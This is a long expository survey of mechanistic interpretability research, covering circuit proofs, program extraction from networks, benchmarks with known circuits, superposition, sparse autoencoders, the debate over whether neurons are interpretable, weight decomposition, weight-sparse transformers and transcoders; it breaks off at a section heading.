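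The main obstacle to short proofs was noise. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a single simple pattern approximates the product with little error. But multiplying the matrices in full takes a lot of computation, so a short proof would approximate each one separately. Gross and colleagues then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee useless. In the real network the errors mostly don't build up, but the researchers had no short explanation for why, and they suspect that in many cases there isn't one.

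Formal methods have not yet produced such a guarantee for a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits with provable guarantees, but relies on verification software that can't yet handle the largest models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study language models such as GPT-2, but they certify only how closely a more readable substitute matches each layer, taken one at a time.

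### Recovering a program

A reconstruction could also be a program. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried to replace recurrent networks with finite automata. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a state vector after each. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with no three 0s in a row needs four states. Three record whether it has just read zero, one or two 0s in a row, and the fourth rejects the string.

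Weiss and colleagues used an older algorithm, L*, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string is acceptable, which they answered by running the network on it. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. For this, they divided the network's possible state vectors into a few regions, treated each region as a state of a second automaton, and compared the two automata. If these classified a string differently, the network's output showed which was wrong. L* used the string as a counterexample if the proposed automaton was wrong, and they divided the regions more finely if the second one was.

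The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It also showed that some networks had learned the wrong rule. A network trained to recognise simple email addresses had made no errors on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the method found that it accepted "25.net". The researchers couldn't extract a good automaton from this network, and suspect that no small one describes it. Even when the search ends successfully, the automaton and the network may still disagree on some strings. The automaton also describes only which strings the network accepts, not how the network's weights update its state vector.

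Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recover programs from the weights of transformers. RASP is a small programming language in which the "select" and "aggregate" operations correspond to an attention head, and element-wise operations correspond to an MLP. They first translate the network into an equivalent program, with a separate variable for every path through the layers. This translation is exact only if the network's rescaling steps can be replaced by linear ones. The program is usually far too long to read, so they remove every part that makes little difference to the output and replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations where they can. They count the result as a success if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

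For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the direct translation into a program had 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced it to three. The pruned program averages the characters to get each one's share of the string, then uses the shares as logits.

A program for checking nested brackets must allow another opening bracket only if fewer than four are open, but averaging gives it each bracket type's share of the string instead of a count. It therefore compares the difference between the two shares with the share of the marker at the start of the string, which always occurs exactly once. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the bracket shares are 3/5 and 1/5, and the marker's share is 1/5. The difference of 2/5 is less than four times the marker's share, so the program allows another opening bracket.

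Decompilation worked mainly for networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. At least one network generalised to the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, and the method succeeded on all eight tasks and nine of the languages. It failed on the remaining three tasks and three languages, where no network generalised. The researchers think these networks rely on tangled shortcuts that don't correspond to any short program. This is plausible, but the method can also miss a program that exists, and either explanation could account for the five failures among networks that did generalise.

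### Networks with known answers

For most trained networks, nobody knows the right explanation, so it's hard to tell whether a method has found it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so that the explanation is known from the start. One of their programs calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP layer marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A method for explaining this network should find those two steps.

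*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) trained a model to recover programs from the transformer weights Tracr had compiled them into. The model reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. But compiled networks are unusually easy to read because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own part of the residual stream.

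In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a set of 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one was a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, they replaced one of the network's activations with one from another input, made the matching swap in the known circuit, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

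This alone doesn't stop parts outside the intended circuit from helping with the computation, so the researchers also swapped activations in those parts and penalised any change in the output. The resulting networks have weights much more like those of ordinary trained networks. Tests on these networks revealed differences between circuit-finding methods, such as poor results for plain attribution patching. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used the same training method to make 100 networks for each of six algorithms that perform one task. They then tested whether they could tell when two networks use the same algorithm.

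The known answer in InterpBench specifies which heads and MLP layers do what, but not how their neurons do it. Each network also performs only one task, so it has few features to represent. A method that succeeds on these networks may still fail on a language model.

### AlgZoo: tiny networks without an explanation

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks, as a challenge to anyone hoping to understand neural networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

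| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on examples. Unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues, the estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about unexplained parts. One test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A harder test, for full understanding, adds up everything surprising that the explanation has to check in the weights and whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy. The total, in bits, must not exceed the number of bits of selection that went into training the network.

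The 10-parameter network passes. The difference between its two logits has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the network gives the right answer as long as one coefficient is larger than the other. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC considers a plausible match for the amount of selection that training applied.

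The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one becomes impractical. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. For the 432-parameter network, it studied individual neurons and could describe five of the 16. One tracks the largest number before the most recent one. Another measures how far the most recent number exceeds that maximum. The other three also compare the most recent number with the maximum of some or all of the numbers so far. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as it includes more complicated neurons. Readers who took up the challenge posted partial accounts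 of more neurons, but like ARC's account, these did not include an estimate of the network's accuracy.

The modular addition network was easier to explain than the 432-parameter network, even though it has more than 200,000 parameters. Its weights repeat the same trigonometric pattern at five frequencies, and one formula describes most of what they do. Nobody has found a comparable pattern in the 432-parameter network. The standards for an explanation also differ. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their formula by measuring the network's outputs on every pair of numbers, whereas ARC wants to predict its network's accuracy without measuring it.

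## Choosing the units: neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights

Nanda and colleagues explained their addition network using ten directions, each spanning many neurons, whereas ARC worked through its list-reading network neuron by neuron. Anyone who reconstructs part of a language model must also choose units, and the explanation is readable only if the units are. A neuron that is active only for Texas can serve as a step between "Dallas" and "Austin", but if it is also active for tennis scores and Korean text, a reader can't tell what its activation means.

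Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that few current tools use neurons as their units. The usual argument against neurons is that they respond to unrelated inputs because the network represents more features than it has neurons. If so, neurons are the wrong units, and researchers have to train a second model to find better ones.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

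Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two studies from 2023 in which neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In one, researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0. In the other, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

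A network can have polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, without having more features than neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, the first as the activations (1, 1) and the second as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis.

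*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a result that such a rotation could explain. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to interpret than those based on neurons. A layer has no more principal components than neurons, so the result is evidence against using neurons as the units, but not evidence for superposition.

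### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is easiest to see in a plane. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can store three features there by placing their directions 120° apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0) \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

To store a set of features, the network adds up their directions. To read feature $i$, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored vector with $d_i$. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so each stored feature shifts the readings of the other two by −0.5. If only one feature is stored, a threshold that turns negative numbers into zero removes this shift.

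| Features present | Stored vector | Readings | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature is present at a time. With two, each reading is only half as strong as it should be, and with all three the features cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that rarely occur together. Most of the features in a language model may be like this, since few sentences mention both Dallas and photosynthesis, for example.

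The first coordinate is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three. If the two coordinates are neurons, superposition has made them polysemantic, and rotating the axes can't fix this because two axes can't line up with three directions. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so a network could store very many features with less interference than in this example. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think there is ample evidence that neural networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

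### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a list of feature activations $f$, usually much longer than $x$ but mostly zeros, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

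Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one learned feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise, on average over many activations,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct every activation using many features, which would not need to mean anything. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

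In the plane, an SAE could use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ as both its encoder and its dictionary, with the offsets at zero. It would then rebuild each single feature exactly. But when the first and second features occur together, it would produce $f = (0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0)$ and rebuild a vector half as long as the original, even though its dictionary is exactly right.

The penalty also pulls activations below their true size. If one feature has a true activation of 1, the SAE is trained to output the $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$. The minimum is at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the activation is 0.9. Later designs avoid this, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the largest activations.

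### Splitting, absorption and what the SAE leaves out

The loss measures reconstruction error and sparsity, and a dictionary can do well on both without matching the features the network uses. One result is feature splitting. Suppose the network has a single feature for punctuation, but its activations differ slightly between commas and full stops. A small SAE may represent both with one feature, with a small error. A larger SAE can lower its loss by learning one feature for commas and another for full stops, because this removes the error and still needs only one active feature at a time. The number and breadth of an SAE's features therefore depend on the size of its dictionary as well as on the network.

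Absorption can do more harm to an explanation. Suppose the network writes a direction $t$ for any city in Texas, and adds a perpendicular direction $c$ for Dallas, both with length 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction would represent Dallas by activating both at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn a combined Dallas feature in the direction $(t+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which represents Dallas exactly with a single activation of about 1.41. The second solution has a lower penalty, so training favors it. The SAE still has a feature that looks like "Texas" and activates on Houston and Austin, but it doesn't activate on "Dallas". A researcher who relied on that feature would wrongly conclude that the model never computed which state Dallas is in.

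The reconstruction also misses part of each activation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit made of SAE features requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which could do more damage. He pointed out that papers usually reported the loss on a linear scale, which makes the damage look small. Leo Gao, who trained large SAEs at OpenAI, broadly agreed but wanted SAEs to also be judged by how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda replied that converting a loss into compute is difficult, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

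Researchers can avoid the damage by adding back the error $x - \hat{x}$, so the model behaves exactly as before. But the error then becomes another unit in the circuit, and nobody knows what it means.

Readable features are not good evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It compares the problem to a brain-imaging study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

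### Measuring neurons before the down-projection

Although neurons are still hard to read, these defects are a reason to check whether learned features were necessary. Arora and colleagues did so for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model is given an incomplete sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", and should assign a higher probability to "like" than to "likes". They compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of features from publicly available SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

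Earlier comparisons had found neurons much less sparse than SAE features, but they measured the MLP at a different point. An MLP in Llama computes

$$a = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,h) \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,a$$

where $h$ is the rescaled residual stream and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The vector $a$ contains the activations of 14,336 neurons. The down-projection $W_{\text{down}}$ turns them into the 4,096 numbers in $m$ that the MLP adds to the stream. Earlier studies had used the numbers in $m$ as their "neurons", but each of those is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations.

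The coordinates of $a$ are special because the network applies its non-linear function to them one at a time. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the vector by 45° to (1.41, 0), applying ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes, so training may favor computations that line up with the neurons. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. The network applies no such function to the residual stream, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing what the network computes, apart from details of the rescaling.

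In practice, though, the stream's coordinates don't seem to be arbitrary. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds that independently trained models have similar patterns of tuning along single coordinates of the stream. This may be because a coordinate that gets most of its input from a few MLP neurons responds to the same things they do, but that explanation hasn't been tested.

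Arora and colleagues chose the highest-scoring units on 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 new pairs, they kept those units and replaced everything else with averages. With scores from integrated gradients, circuits made from $a$ were about one-hundredth the size of circuits made from $m$, which removed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features.

### How RelP scores a neuron

A better way of scoring neurons closed the rest of the gap. RelP scores a neuron $v$ by attribution patching with a changed gradient:

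$$\text{score}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial\, m_{\text{frozen}}(x)}{\partial v}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two sentences, and $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the logit difference in a version of the network that gives the same outputs on $x$ but treats parts of its non-linear steps as constants. RelP holds the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values on $x$. It does the same for $\sigma(z)$, the number between 0 and 1 by which SiLU multiplies its input $z$.

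SiLU reaches its lowest point, −0.28, at $z \approx -1.28$. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero, and multiplying the input by the gradient assigns the input a contribution of zero. RelP instead multiplies −1.28 by the fixed factor of 0.22 and gets −0.28, the actual output.

RelP also changes how it assigns credit for products. Suppose the gate in Llama's MLP multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6. The gradient with respect to the first number is 3 and with respect to the second is 2, so the usual calculation credits each with 6, or 12 in total. RelP halves the gradients, so each number gets 3 and the credit adds up to the neuron's output of 6.

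These changes matter a lot in some networks. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large on the name task, *RelP* reports a correlation of 0.956 between its estimates and the true effects of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching.

With RelP, about 200 of Llama's neurons (counting a neuron once for each word position where it appears) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. This made the neuron circuits as sparse as SAE circuits, and unlike SAE circuits, they had no error terms. The connections were less sparse, and even the best method for choosing them needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

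### A Texas circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in the chat version of the same Llama model. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then chose 23 of them whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups: the idea of a capital, the idea of a state, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found with learned features in a different model.

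To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each one's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", five of the six. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The 23 neurons were chosen by human judgement, which favoured those with sensible descriptions. The experiment therefore shows only that some of the 257 neurons behind "Austin" are readable. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

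According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), it is unsettled whether neurons are adequate units. The paper contrasts these results with an earlier finding by Anthropic's researchers that neurons did worse than the features of transcoders, which are trained imitations of MLP layers. Arora and colleagues object that the earlier comparison selected neurons by how active they were. A neuron can be very active without affecting the answer, so the comparison may have underrated neurons.

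### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, made a much broader claim. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread it. One piece of that evidence was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and his co-author took this as a sign that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. When he re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

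InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This counts against the idea that small networks combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons. If they did, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret.

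For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In a gated MLP the activation can take either sign, so a neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, and the two may have different uses.

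The estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons that pick up related patterns during training. One that first detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and considers it orderly growth, but a stricter judge might count three jobs. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations the judge includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying heavily on any single score.

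### Testing the claim

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP consists of many small "experts" and a router chooses a few for each token. Zeroing the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but a minority were genuinely polysemantic.

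AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where a neuron fired from random text. The researchers also disabled neurons and replaced their activations with ones simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation of this kind could have repaired.

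The 95% figure is easier to reach than it sounds. If a neuron responds only to certain statements about Colorado, the description "Colorado" will still separate its passages from random text almost perfectly, without specifying which statements those are. The simulation is the better test because it checks whether the description can be used to predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token.

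The 2.9% increase is also hard to judge because, as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs, a small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

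| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. In the model that Tigges and colleagues used, the original test had left untouched an expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together brought it down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens they received.

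These counts show that even if a model uses only a small percentage of its neurons on each token, that can still be far more than anyone could read. They are not a direct objection to Arora's circuits, because a circuit for "like" rather than "likes" only has to preserve the difference between two logits, while preserving a model's predictions about a whole text requires everything it uses for grammar, topic, style and so on.

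### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap instead looked at neurons' output vectors, which stay the same whatever made the neuron active. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and its automatic description mentions no common element, but in both cases it adds "John", which is the author's name and the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper.

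The researchers interpreted the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. These results fit the idea that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable. However, the lens only covers single-token concepts, so the results have the same limit.

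*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same authors, tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

### What the critics dispute

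The best-known criticisms came before the November experiments. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability, and Jacob Hilton of ARC thought it gave the public an unrealistic view of how much researchers understand. Cammarata himself said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

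Goodfire's published measurements partly answer Potts's first complaint, but his second still stands, because even if every neuron has a clear role, someone has to work out how thousands of them interact to produce an answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) also questions whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are not public. testingthewaters adds that one original aim of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour, including on unfamiliar inputs. Descriptions based on the text that currently activates a neuron may not cover such inputs.

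Specifying where superposition is claimed to occur resolves part of the disagreement. The 32 MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain about 459,000 neurons, all of which write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be perpendicular, so even if each neuron stood for exactly one concept, the stream would have to hold those concepts in superposition. Such neurons would remove the need to learn new units for the MLPs, but they wouldn't make the stream's coordinates interpretable, and they don't cover the attention heads.

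### Splitting the weights

Neurons and SAE features are both ways of dividing up activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also from Goodfire, divides up the weights instead. It argues that an SAE or transcoder describes the computation in a form that the network doesn't have, which makes it hard to tell which weights to edit to change a behaviour. A description in terms of weights should also apply to both attention and MLP layers.

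The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each piece measures how far the activation $x$ extends along one direction, $v_c$, and outputs a proportional multiple of another direction, $u_c$. If $x$ is perpendicular to $v_c$, the piece adds nothing to the output on that input. A correction term makes up any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original matrix.

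There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the network only feeds this matrix multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The first split needs both pieces for every input. In the second, (1, 1) needs only the left piece, because the right piece maps it to zero, and (1, −1) needs only the right piece. The method looks for splits like the second, in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. It can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it isn't limited to perpendicular directions and can deal with superposition.

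The method must choose which pieces an input needs so that removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged, as described earlier. Its predecessor tested random combinations of partial removals. The newer version searches for the combinations that change the output most and trains the pieces to preserve the output even under those removals. This should also prevent feature splitting. If two pieces contained the same operation, the model would carry it out twice with both in place, and removing one would change the result.

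The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders under standard training, with similar readability and less feature splitting. In the attention layers, a single piece often spanned several heads. Two pieces, from the matrices that determine where the heads attend, together detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also used their account of the pieces to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions. This is a stronger test of understanding than labelling the pieces.

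The results so far come from a model less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model that Arora and colleagues studied. They also depend on the assumption that networks trained on real data have "true" mechanisms for a method to find, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote.

### Training networks with mostly zero weights

All these methods look for readable units in a network that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained transformers to be easier to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This leaves each neuron with few enough connections for a person to follow, whereas a neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every dimension of the residual stream.

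The researchers then pruned the models to find the parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark. The circuit has few enough units and connections for a person to read. Arora and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sparse architectures are easier to interpret. They suggest that ordinary models may be moving in the same direction, because gated MLPs and mixtures of experts also encourage sparse activity.

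Sparsity makes these models easier to read but weakens their performance. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The circuits in a sparse model also explain only that model's outputs. To use them to explain why an existing model answered "Austin", researchers would have to show that both models compute the answer in the same way. Gao and colleagues had only preliminary results from linking sparse models to ordinary ones.

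## Circuit tracing with replacement models

Researchers can swap an existing model's MLP layers for a more readable imitation instead of training a new model to be readable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the version of this method that Anthropic's researchers used to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Dallas prompt with "Austin". The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features were active on one prompt and how much each contributed to later features.

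### Transcoders

An SAE rewrites the activations at one point in a network, so it describes what the network has computed by then but not how. A transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input $x$ of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output $y$:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The numbers in $a$ are feature activations, and as with an SAE, training penalises them so that only a few features are active at a time. Tracing how an SAE feature before an MLP affects one after it means following the effect through thousands of neurons and their non-linear functions. Transcoder features replace those neurons. Each one reads one direction before the MLP and writes another after it, so its direct effect on a later feature depends only on how well the direction it writes matches the direction the later feature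 reads. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024) used this property to trace circuits, and found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the imitation of that layer's MLP are

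$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell) \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves numbers above a threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero. The imitation of the third MLP, for example, is the sum of what the features in layers 1, 2 and 3 write there. Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

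where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ contains all the output vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and there is less pressure to shrink large activations. Multiplying by the length of the output vectors does the same job as fixing the length of an SAE's directions at 1.

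The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model averaged 88 active features per token, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku averaged 235, with an error of about 21.7%. Setting up the method takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 processor.

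### A model that matches on one prompt

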